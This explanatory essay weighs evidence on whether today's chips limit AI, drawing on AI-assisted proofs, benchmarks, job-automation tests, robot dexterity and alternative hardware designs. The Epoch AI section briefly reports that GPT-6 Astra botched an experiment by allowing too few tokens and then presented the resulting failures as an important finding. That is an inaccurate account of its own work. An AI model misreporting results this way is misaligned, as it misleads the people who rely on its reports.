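What programs have already done is firmer evidence than any forecast of what a human-level machine would cost, because such forecasts rest on a guess about how much computation the machine needs. If a program on existing chips does a task, those chips are powerful enough for that task, regardless of any argument about neurons or energy. A failure proves much less about the chips, because the program may be badly designed or its developers may have lacked the right data. A skeptic who blames the chips has to rule out both of those explanations.

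Successes also need careful interpretation. If a person guided the program, the result shows only what the two could do together. A high test score is weaker evidence than a new piece of work, because the score may partly reflect training on similar questions.

### Mathematical proofs

A proof of an open problem is strong evidence, because developers cannot train a program on an answer that nobody knows. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

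The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of the true count. Bernhard Riemann stated it differently in 1859, conjecturing that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on one line.

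According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

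That was in August. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that this is much stricter than asking another language model whether a proof looks convincing, though people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. By the day after the announcement, independent mathematicians had verified the steps with several checking programs, and two organizations that support Lean and its library had endorsed the result as a proof of the original conjecture.

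MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore doesn't show that a machine could have found the proof without an expert.

This result does show that a program's failure is weak evidence that its chips are inadequate. Claude's attempt had failed as of August but succeeded fifteen weeks later, still on ordinary digital chips. The difference may have come from a better model, more computing time or Alpöge's guidance.

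Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. A shortcut computes the determinant with only a few thousand multiplications. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

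In September an internal OpenAI model had already settled another famous problem by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians had sometimes used awkward artificial forces to make fluids behave oddly, but the prize problem allows only smooth forces. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result in November. In physics, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open theoretical problems.

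A skeptic can fairly say that mathematics is an unusually good subject for machines. A computer can check every attempt, so a model can practice on enormous numbers of problems and discard whatever fails. Ability in mathematics also doesn't carry over evenly to other subjects. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems. Yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 points to 167 on Epoch AI's index. Both models run on digital silicon, so their different strengths more likely come from their training than from the chips.

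### Unfamiliar games and expert questions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of colored squares, has a few possible actions, and must work out what the actions do and how to win. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation made the test to measure how well a program handles something new, as opposed to how much it knows. When the foundation published the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games.

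| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Standard | under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

The November figures are ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in another review by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted setup suits OpenAI's models. The software company MindStudio explains in an article about the September result that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. MindStudio thinks this may be a realistic test, since OpenAI's products normally work that way, but objects to comparing the result with older models that did not have the same help.

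The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent after a change in the surrounding software, so weak chips cannot explain the lower score. The rise in scores since March did not depend on a new type of chip either, although developers may well have used more chips than before. ARC Prize itself warned that mastering the benchmark does not prove general intelligence.

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge and reasoning with 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Each question has one definite answer that a computer can mark. Long Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 74.2 percent with tools.

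The low starting point was partly deliberate, because the organizers removed questions that the models of the time could answer. The later model also had tools, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. Even so, programs on existing chips can clearly answer most of these questions, and few people could answer the ones outside their own field.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

Tasks at work seldom have one definite answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own research without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

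The average covers large differences between types of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference code. The gains Fu expects from better software therefore still depend on human engineers.

These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give the agents. If researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the progress. In September, in an earlier report with the same title, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to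 pursue.

Outside evaluators also see fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Nobody has shown that the remaining failures at OpenAI come from hardware. The same model can be good at monitoring and bad at inference code on identical chips, which suggests that the cause is its training or the difficulty of the task. Chips could still be part of the cause if the harder tasks need a much larger model or much longer reasoning than OpenAI can afford to run.

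### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

How close today's programs come to human level depends on what the definition includes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts a machine as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, but points out that the standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. He also says the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which would meet part of Dettmers's strict definition.

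Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had led the estimate of the CMOS limit, tried to automate his job there. The models failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended his attempt to five categories of work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

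They graded each result against a rubric, a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the machine. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

Meeting 65 percent of the requirements is not the same as doing 65 percent of the work, because a person still has to find and fix the faults in the report, and the requirements a model misses may be the hardest ones. The models were good at suggesting research directions, for instance, but bad at turning them into workable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment or for picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic with many examples of Epoch's style to look at, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read, while a human designer made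 a simple chart.

GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a small experiment it ran on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Many people would call that a silly mistake, so Mollick's remark about simple errors may not hold for every leading model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee on any task, though two Claude models met the standard it would expect of a contractor when they analyzed a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, though the two were roughly level on the index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse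 existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

A shortage of computing power probably does not explain all this. With more computing time, a model could make ten attempts instead of one, but that would not help much if it could not tell which was best. The 17-point difference between two models of similar general ability also suggests that training matters a great deal. Developers can easily train a model to write code that passes a test, because a computer can grade the result, but they have no automatic way to grade whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking.

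The limits are also shrinking. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Hong graded both rounds the same way, the next version of Fable gained 17 points within weeks. Hardware skeptics would need to explain why progress on judgment should stop between 82 and 100 percent.

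### Learning on the job

A new employee improves with practice, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Anything the model learns later has to fit into the text it is working on or into notes it can reread.

In July 2026 Bogaart and colleagues introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve at the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* by playing it repeatedly. They concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience. Newer models may do better, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. Those games are small, however, and learning one is much less demanding than mastering a profession over several years.

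The usual explanation for the weakness is a flaw in the learning method. When a neural network adjusts its weights to fit new material, it tends to overwrite some of what it learned before. A faster chip would run the same method more quickly, with the same overwriting. Adjusting the weights takes only about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the amount of computation is not the obstacle.

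Hardware skeptics have a better argument about memory. If every user had a personal copy of a model that kept learning, a chip could no longer fetch one set of weights for many users at once, and serving them would cost much more. Brains do not have this problem because each has its own synapses and uses them in place. But a company can store what each copy has learned as a small set of extra weights and let users share the rest. Nobody has shown that these extra weights would be too few for learning a job.

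### How much data does learning take?

Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in twenty years. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much text.

The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because people also learn by seeing, touching and trying things out, evolution gave their brains a head start, and the model learned about far more subjects than any person does. But people still clearly need fewer examples of most things, and there may not be enough data for present methods to learn skills that nobody has written down.

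One possible reason is that a brain does more computation for each word. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain's abilities. At that rate, a brain would do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, or 4 × 10^15 for each word. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training, or 2.4 × 10^12 for each token. By this rough calculation, a brain does well over a thousand times as much computation per word, although it spends much of that on vision and movement.

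Even if machines could learn from less text by doing more computation per word, existing chips could supply that computation. The Llama run used sixty times as much computation as the brain would in twenty years, so Meta could have used the same amount on much less text. Researchers lack a method that makes good use of the extra computation. But if the brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimated, it does about 6 × 10^29 FLOP in twenty years, some 17,000 times as much as the Llama run. In that case, weak hardware might be the reason that machines need so much data.

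### Robot hands

The widest gap between machines and people is in physical work. Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it is easier to make machines reason like adults than perceive and move like small children, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. Evolution had much longer to refine movement than mathematical ability. Programs can also learn mathematics from a vast amount of text, while people can hardly describe how they tie a shoelace.

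Rodney Brooks argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoid robots in a way that cannot work. Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots manual skills mainly with videos of people at work. Brooks objects that a video does not record what the hands feel.

He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she failed several times to pick up a match, fumbled to turn it the right way round, and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. No laboratory had built anything comparable for a robot.

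Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had long ago found good ways to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable technology for storing touch and playing it back. He also suspects that humanoid robots are learning the wrong thing. They learn which action to take for each state of their sensors, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

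None of these reasons has much to do with chips. A robot hand with 17,000 sensors, each read a thousand times a second at one byte per reading, would produce 17 million bytes a second. An ordinary high-definition camera produces about ten times as much before compression. Existing chips should therefore be able to process touch, once someone can build the sensors and collect the data.

Limited computing power once held robots back. Brooks recalls that the grippers he used in the 1970s had no cameras, because the computing power needed to guide the hand by sight would have made the product too expensive. A similar gripper that his company sold in the 2010s had a camera, because ordinary chips had become cheap enough.

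Robots can do some physical work without a sense of touch. Brooks himself mentions driverless taxis, which people now expect to drive at a human level in cities. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry in real homes. Practice and human corrections more than doubled the speed at which they completed some of the hardest tasks, and roughly halved the failures. These robots also learned from experience, though engineers retrained the model between rounds of practice.

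These successes are consistent with Brooks's view, because he expects some tasks to need very little touch. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot can fold a towel with a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. Holson has proposed harder tests for robots, all of which an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands.

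*Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on a trial of robots that swap cables and restart servers in data centres. This work is useful, but a company can arrange a data centre to suit its robots, and a trial does not show that they are reliable. According to Scientific American, most humanoid robots still learn from human operators or in simulators, and experts disagree widely about how soon that will change. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips for robots, said in March 2025 that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

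A robot faces a hardware limit that a data centre does not, because it may have to carry its own computer and battery. If its program has 10 billion bytes of weights and must react a hundred times a second, it has to read a trillion bytes a second from memory. A good gaming card can manage about that much, but it uses several hundred watts. Designers can reduce the load by having a large model plan a few times a second while a small one controls the fingers. It is unknown whether that is enough for human dexterity, but more efficient memory would help.

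## Would a different kind of hardware do better?

On a conventional chip, fetching numbers from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with them. Most alternatives to the GPU are designed to avoid this energy use. Some put memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and some do the arithmetic inside the memory. Others compute with light, random noise, quantum states or living cells.

Several of these alternatives are semiconductor chips. Loihi 2, Intel's brain-inspired processor, is made of ordinary CMOS transistors, and most analog memory arrays are built on top of silicon circuits. If Loihi 2 could do something that GPUs never could, the industry would need a new hardware architecture but could still build it in silicon.

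### One weighted sum on two chips

Neural networks use most of their computing time on weighted sums. For example, an artificial neuron with inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 and respective weights of 10 and 30 has a weighted sum of 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.

A GPU fetches each weight, multiplies it by its input and adds the products. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit weight from main memory takes about 80 picojoules, while multiplying it takes about 0.15.

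An analog in-memory array never fetches the weights. It is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a small device at each crossing. The device's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, represents the weight. For example, two devices on the same vertical wire might have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. If the chip applies 0.2 volts to the first device's horizontal wire and 0.1 volts to the second's, 2 microamperes flow through the first device and 3 through the second, because current equals voltage times conductance. The two currents add together in the vertical wire, and the chip gets the answer by measuring the total, 5 microamperes.

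Every vertical wire does this at the same time, so a grid with 256 wires in each direction does 65,536 multiplications in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two devices per weight and subtract one current from the other.

The devices can be flash memory cells, which trap electric charge, or newer kinds such as phase-change memory. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, favor a ferroelectric diode, which stores 3 to 5 bits and keeps them without power for more than ten years. The largest array they describe holds 2 kilobytes. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights would need two million times that capacity.

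### What the converters cost

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert each input number into a voltage and each output current back into a number. Each column of the grid needs one output conversion, so in a column of 256 devices, the energy of that conversion is spread over 256 multiplications.

If converting a current to an 8-bit number takes 2 picojoules, and each conversion covers 256 multiplications, it adds only 0.008 picojoules to each one, about a twentieth of what the GPU's arithmetic takes. But each extra bit of precision at least doubles the converter's energy, and quadruples it when thermal noise limits the measurement. A 12-bit conversion would therefore take between 32 and 512 picojoules, or 0.13 to 2 per multiplication, which ranges from about as much energy as the GPU's arithmetic to perhaps thirteen times as much. The exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit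 inputs and 4-bit weights can take 20 bits, so designers have to round off most of those bits.

The array still saves the energy of fetching the weights, but this saving matters less when a GPU serves many users at once and shares each fetch among them. Analog arrays therefore look best when the task tolerates low precision and a GPU would serve few users at once.

Working designs show the same trade-off. In ISAAC, an influential 2016 design for an in-memory chip, the output converters used more than half the power of the main computing blocks. HERMES, an analog research chip from IBM, has a fast mode and a more precise mode that takes four readings instead of one. Katti and colleagues list its efficiency as 9.76 trillion operations per joule in the fast mode and 2.48 trillion in the precise one. They give 5.65 trillion for NVIDIA's H100, but that figure assumes that half the weights are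 zero and the GPU can skip those multiplications. Without this assumption, the H100 is about as efficient as HERMES in its precise mode. IBM made HERMES with an older manufacturing process, so a newer version might do better.

Katti and colleagues consider the converters a secondary problem for HERMES and are more concerned that its memory devices vary and hold too few weights. The chip has 64 grids of 256 by 256, or about 4.2 million weights, so a model with 8 billion weights would need around 1,900 chips. An analog array needs a separate device for every weight in the model, whereas a GPU can quickly load new weights over old ones.

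### An 8-billion-weight model on noisy memory

Analog weights are also inexact. *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (James, 2020) lists faults such as drifting resistance, aging, outright failure and a limited number of stable levels.

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect language models with 8 billion weights. They used a cluster of 16 analog chips with flash memory to compute the weighted sums that use fixed weights, and digital hardware for everything else. The noise in the chips was equivalent to changing each weight at random by about 15 percent. The models then answered primary-school-level math word problems from the GSM8K collection.

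| Model | Correct on digital hardware | Correct with analog chips | Energy per answer (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 74.8% | 51.2% | not given |
| LLaDA, 64 steps | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.41 |
| LLaDA, 256 steps | 70.2% | 62.8% | 1.59 |
| LLaDA, 512 steps | 74.1% | 71.2% | 3.15 |

Llama 3 writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. If noise makes it write "wine" instead of "water", the mistake affects everything that follows. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with blanks and fills in its highest-probability predictions first, so it can leave an uncertain word blank until the surrounding text makes the answer clearer.

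Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing a small diffusion model to choose certain words early. When it had to choose immediately, 83.5 percent of the later text differed from what it would otherwise have written, compared with 26.5 percent when it could wait eight rounds. They also checked whether the noise averaged out over many steps. Drawing new noise at each step gave no consistent benefit, so averaging is probably not the reason.

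The experiment shows that a suitable model architecture can make up for much of the noise. But the extra steps take energy, and Feng and colleagues do not compare the total energy use with a GPU's. Even with 512 steps, LLaDA on analog chips did slightly worse than Llama 3 on digital ones.

Analog arrays suit fixed weights because the chip can set them once and use them for months. A language model also stores values about the current conversation, which change with every token. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) finds that noise does the most damage to the values for the first tokens and the most recent ones. Protecting only those values would take fewer resources than protecting all of them.

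### Chips that borrow from the brain

Neuromorphic chips copy features of nervous systems. Each artificial neuron keeps its own changing state and has its memory nearby. It typically sends a signal only in response to an event, so it uses little energy when idle.

Communication takes energy in the brain too. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy sending signals as computing with them. Brains seem to limit this energy use by sending few signals, and neuromorphic designers try to do the same.

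Intel's Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores, each with its own memory, and sends only values that aren't zero. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to this chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. In most of the model, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. They ran one block of the model on a chip and used the measurements to estimate how the whole model would perform.

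They compared Loihi 2 with an H100 and with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module for robots and other devices. These are the results for a single user and a text of 16,000 tokens.

| Chip and model | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written (millijoules) | Energy per token read (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 3.7 |
| H100, same model | 13.5 | 9,800 | 0.9 |
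| Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 12.8 | 1,200 | 11.5 |

Loihi 2 used a third as much energy as the Jetson to write a token, or a little over half as much with shorter texts. It used about 4 percent as much as the H100. But the H100 used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 to read a token, because it could process many tokens at once.

An H100 that writes for one user with such a small model is almost idle. Two other studies show how much this underuse can distort a comparison. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, a 2025 study of speech recognition, a Jetson used up to 20 times less energy per recording when it processed many together, though each took longer. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson at removing noise from sound. Loihi 2 used 32 times less energy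 when the Jetson processed one time step at a time, but only 3.3 times less when the Jetson processed ten together. The Jetson also used 32-bit numbers, while Loihi 2 had 8-bit weights, so better software could narrow the gap further.

The language model on Loihi 2 was not very good, averaging 39.6 percent on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would give about 33 percent. Converting it to 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values for Loihi 2 did not lower its score. Qwen2, a transformer with 500 million weights that Abreu and colleagues also ran on the Jetson, scored 51.1 percent. They think more careful training would close much of this gap.

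Digital chips have also caught up with Loihi 2's rated efficiency. Katti and colleagues put Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, nearly three times their figure for the H100. Rubin now performs about as many per joule, although on 4-bit numbers. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to be most useful in the near future in drones, sensors and robots, where power is scarce and data arrives a little at a time. Loihi has already controlled an insect-sized drone.

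### NorthPole and the value of nearby memory

IBM's NorthPole takes only one main idea from the brain, keeping memory next to computation. It is a digital chip that does ordinary arithmetic on low-precision numbers. It holds all of a model's weights and intermediate results in its own memory, so it fetches only the input from outside.

The disadvantage is that one chip has only 224 million bytes of memory, less than a thousandth of Rubin's. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards to run a model with 8 billion weights. A rack of 288 cards could run three copies of the model on about 30 kilowatts. If each copy serves 28 users and produces a token for each of them every 2.8 milliseconds, the rack produces about 30,000 tokens a second, or about one per joule.

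In NVIDIA's test, Rubin racks used 2.4 joules per token on Kimi K3, a much larger model, so NorthPole does not seem to have an energy advantage over the newest GPUs. But IBM made NorthPole with an older process, and it responds much faster. In 2024, IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards running a model with 3 billion weights produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the fastest-responding GPU in its comparison. That test suits NorthPole, because a GPU that must respond very quickly can share each fetch among only a few users. Accuracy with 4-bit weights was almost the same as at full precision.

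These results support skeptics who blame the separation of memory and processor. They give no reason to abandon CMOS, which NorthPole uses throughout.

### Computing with light

An optical chip can multiply by dimming a beam. The beam's brightness represents the input, and the fraction of light that a filter lets through represents the weight. A detector that collects several beams then adds the products. Light can travel across a chip without charging a wire, and beams of different colors can share the same channel.

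In return, designers give up density, because optical parts cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which makes them many times wider than a transistor. Light is also hard to store, and lasers use power. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* points out that the results usually have to be digitized, which requires "power-hungry" converters.

Some designers therefore combine light with electronics. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* describes processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence that use light for the inputs and electronics to add up the products, with nearly digital precision. Microsoft's machine, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025), passes signals repeatedly between optical and electronic parts without converting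 them to digital form. It has run only very small models.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), avoids repeated conversions by using light only for the last step. UCLA's *Sustainable Generative AI* describes a digital program that prepares a pattern and an optical decoder that turns it into a picture in a single pass. The researchers compared it with a conventional model that used 1,000 steps. The method works because the optical part has one fixed job. A language model uses each token it writes to produce the next one, so it cannot finish in a single pass.

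### Letting noise do the work

Today's best transistors use roughly ten thousand times the energy of thermal motion each time they switch, far more than they need to prevent errors from thermal noise. Thermodynamic chips use this noise to compute instead of suppressing it.

Image generators called diffusion models add random noise to pictures until nothing recognizable remains, then learn to reverse the process. A GPU has to calculate the random numbers and every step of the reversal. According to TechRadar's *Could 'thermodynamic computing' unlock the true possibilities of AI?*, a thermodynamic computer would let natural fluctuations in its components degrade the picture. Training would adjust the connections between the components so that their fluctuations could recreate it.

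Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculates that generating images with thermodynamic computing could take a ten-billionth of the energy current image generators use, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Thermodynamic computing' could slash energy use of AI image generation*. Nobody has worked out how to build hardware that does this for complex images. Chips that rely on noise are also poorly suited to exact arithmetic, because they give a slightly different answer each time.

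Oscillators offer another way to compute with physics. Two pendulum clocks on the same shelf can fall into step because each slightly pushes the other. The Kuramoto model describes this with one equation per oscillator:

speed of oscillator i = its natural speed + the sum, over every other oscillator j, of (strength of the link between i and j) × sin(phase of j − phase of i).

An oscillator's phase is how far it is through its cycle. The strengths of the links between oscillators can serve as a network's weights. Unconventional's *Un-0* is an image generator based on this model. It starts the oscillators at random phases, lets them influence each other, and decodes the final phases into a picture.

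Unconventional AI, the American start-up that made Un-0, aims to cut energy use a thousandfold. But The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* notes that Un-0 runs as a simulation on conventional hardware and that the company had not built a chip when it released the model in June 2026. Ramesh (2026), in *Naveen Rao’s startup launches oscillator-based AI model Un-0*, reports that versions of Un-0 have between 1.3 million and 322 million weights and that its pictures are comparable in quality to those of early diffusion models, but the pictures are only 64 pixels wide.

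Comparisons of energy per operation can overstate how much a design saves overall. The American Institute of Physics reports on a design in which oscillators replace one layer of an image-recognition network. One of the researchers says it uses about a millionth as much energy per operation as a GPU. The researchers modeled the network using measurements of a device. If the replaced layer had used 90 percent of the network's energy, eliminating all of that energy use would make the whole network only ten times as efficient.

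### Quantum computers and living neurons

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of n qubits takes up to 2^n numbers, and one operation can change all of them. But measuring the qubits gives only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and people know how to do this only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

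Language models are a poor match for quantum computers. Loading a model's billions of weights could take more time than the faster calculation saves, and each measurement would reveal little of the result. Katti and colleagues expect quantum computers to become 10,000 to a million times as efficient as 2020 chips on narrow classes of algorithms, but not before the second half of the century. Dettmers once saw quantum computing as the only way to AGI, and gave it until about 2037.

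A few researchers use real neurons instead of imitating them. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes had learned to play the video game *Pong*, though badly. The electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. The rallies grew longer within minutes.

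At the brain's rate of power use, 800,000 neurons would need less than a fifth of a milliwatt, although the equipment that keeps them alive uses far more. Cortical Labs began selling a version called CL1 in 2025, for about $35,000, with cells that live for up to six months. When the cells die, whatever they have learned is lost, because nobody can read out the strengths of their connections and load them into another dish.

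### A hundredfold gain, but over what?

Katti and colleagues do not expect a revolution from any of these machines soon. They think combinations of analog and digital circuits, including in-memory and neuromorphic designs, could plausibly become 10 to 100 times as efficient within 10 to 20 years while remaining compatible with commercial manufacturing.

The baseline for these gains is 28-nanometre CMOS in 2020, already an old process by then. NVIDIA's A100, released that year, used a much newer one. Digital chips have also improved since. If their efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year, it will increase about 29-fold in ten years, well within the range projected for the alternatives. The projected gain would therefore matter most if progress in digital chips stopped.

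Katti and colleagues believe that CMOS efficiency is ceasing to improve. They put the minimum energy at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cite Ho and colleagues as one source. But Rubin already uses only about 67 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is about 0.2 femtojoules. The case for switching to different hardware soon is therefore weaker than Katti and colleagues suggest, although memory remains a problem that smaller transistors will not solve.

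Saving energy also has a limited effect on costs, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running a machine on Rubin chips. A chip that used no electricity but cost the same to make would save that tenth, plus part of the cost of cooling. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would need new hardware to be cheaper to manufacture for the same work, and few studies that report energy savings estimate manufacturing costs.

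### The hardware lottery

Supporters of alternative hardware can explain its slow progress with an argument from Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at doing many multiplications in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and a year later another group did similar work with a handful of GPUs.

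If Hooker is right, the transformer may have succeeded partly because it suits GPUs, and the chip industry then designed its next GPUs to suit transformers. A better idea that needs different hardware could still fail because no one can test it at scale.

Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, go further and argue that a mind cannot be separated from the physics that produces it. They imagine aliens whose brains communicate by laser light. Sending information a long way would take these brains very little energy, so they would probably have a different structure from ours and think differently.

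This is an argument for new kinds of hardware, but also against copying the brain too closely. Spikes may suit a brain that sends signals with ions but have no advantage in silicon. Lavdevant and colleagues complain that neuromorphic engineers have usually turned biology into an idealized mathematical model and then forced circuits to follow it. They prefer the example of the silicon retina, a light sensor that Carver Mead and others built in the 1980s. Transistors naturally respond to signals roughly as a retina does, so the sensor could sharpen edges and handle a wide range of brightness without further effort.

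Feng and colleagues' experiment partly supports this view. Llama 3 did badly on analog chips, but a model that could revise its plans did much better, so someone who tested only Llama 3 would have underestimated the hardware.

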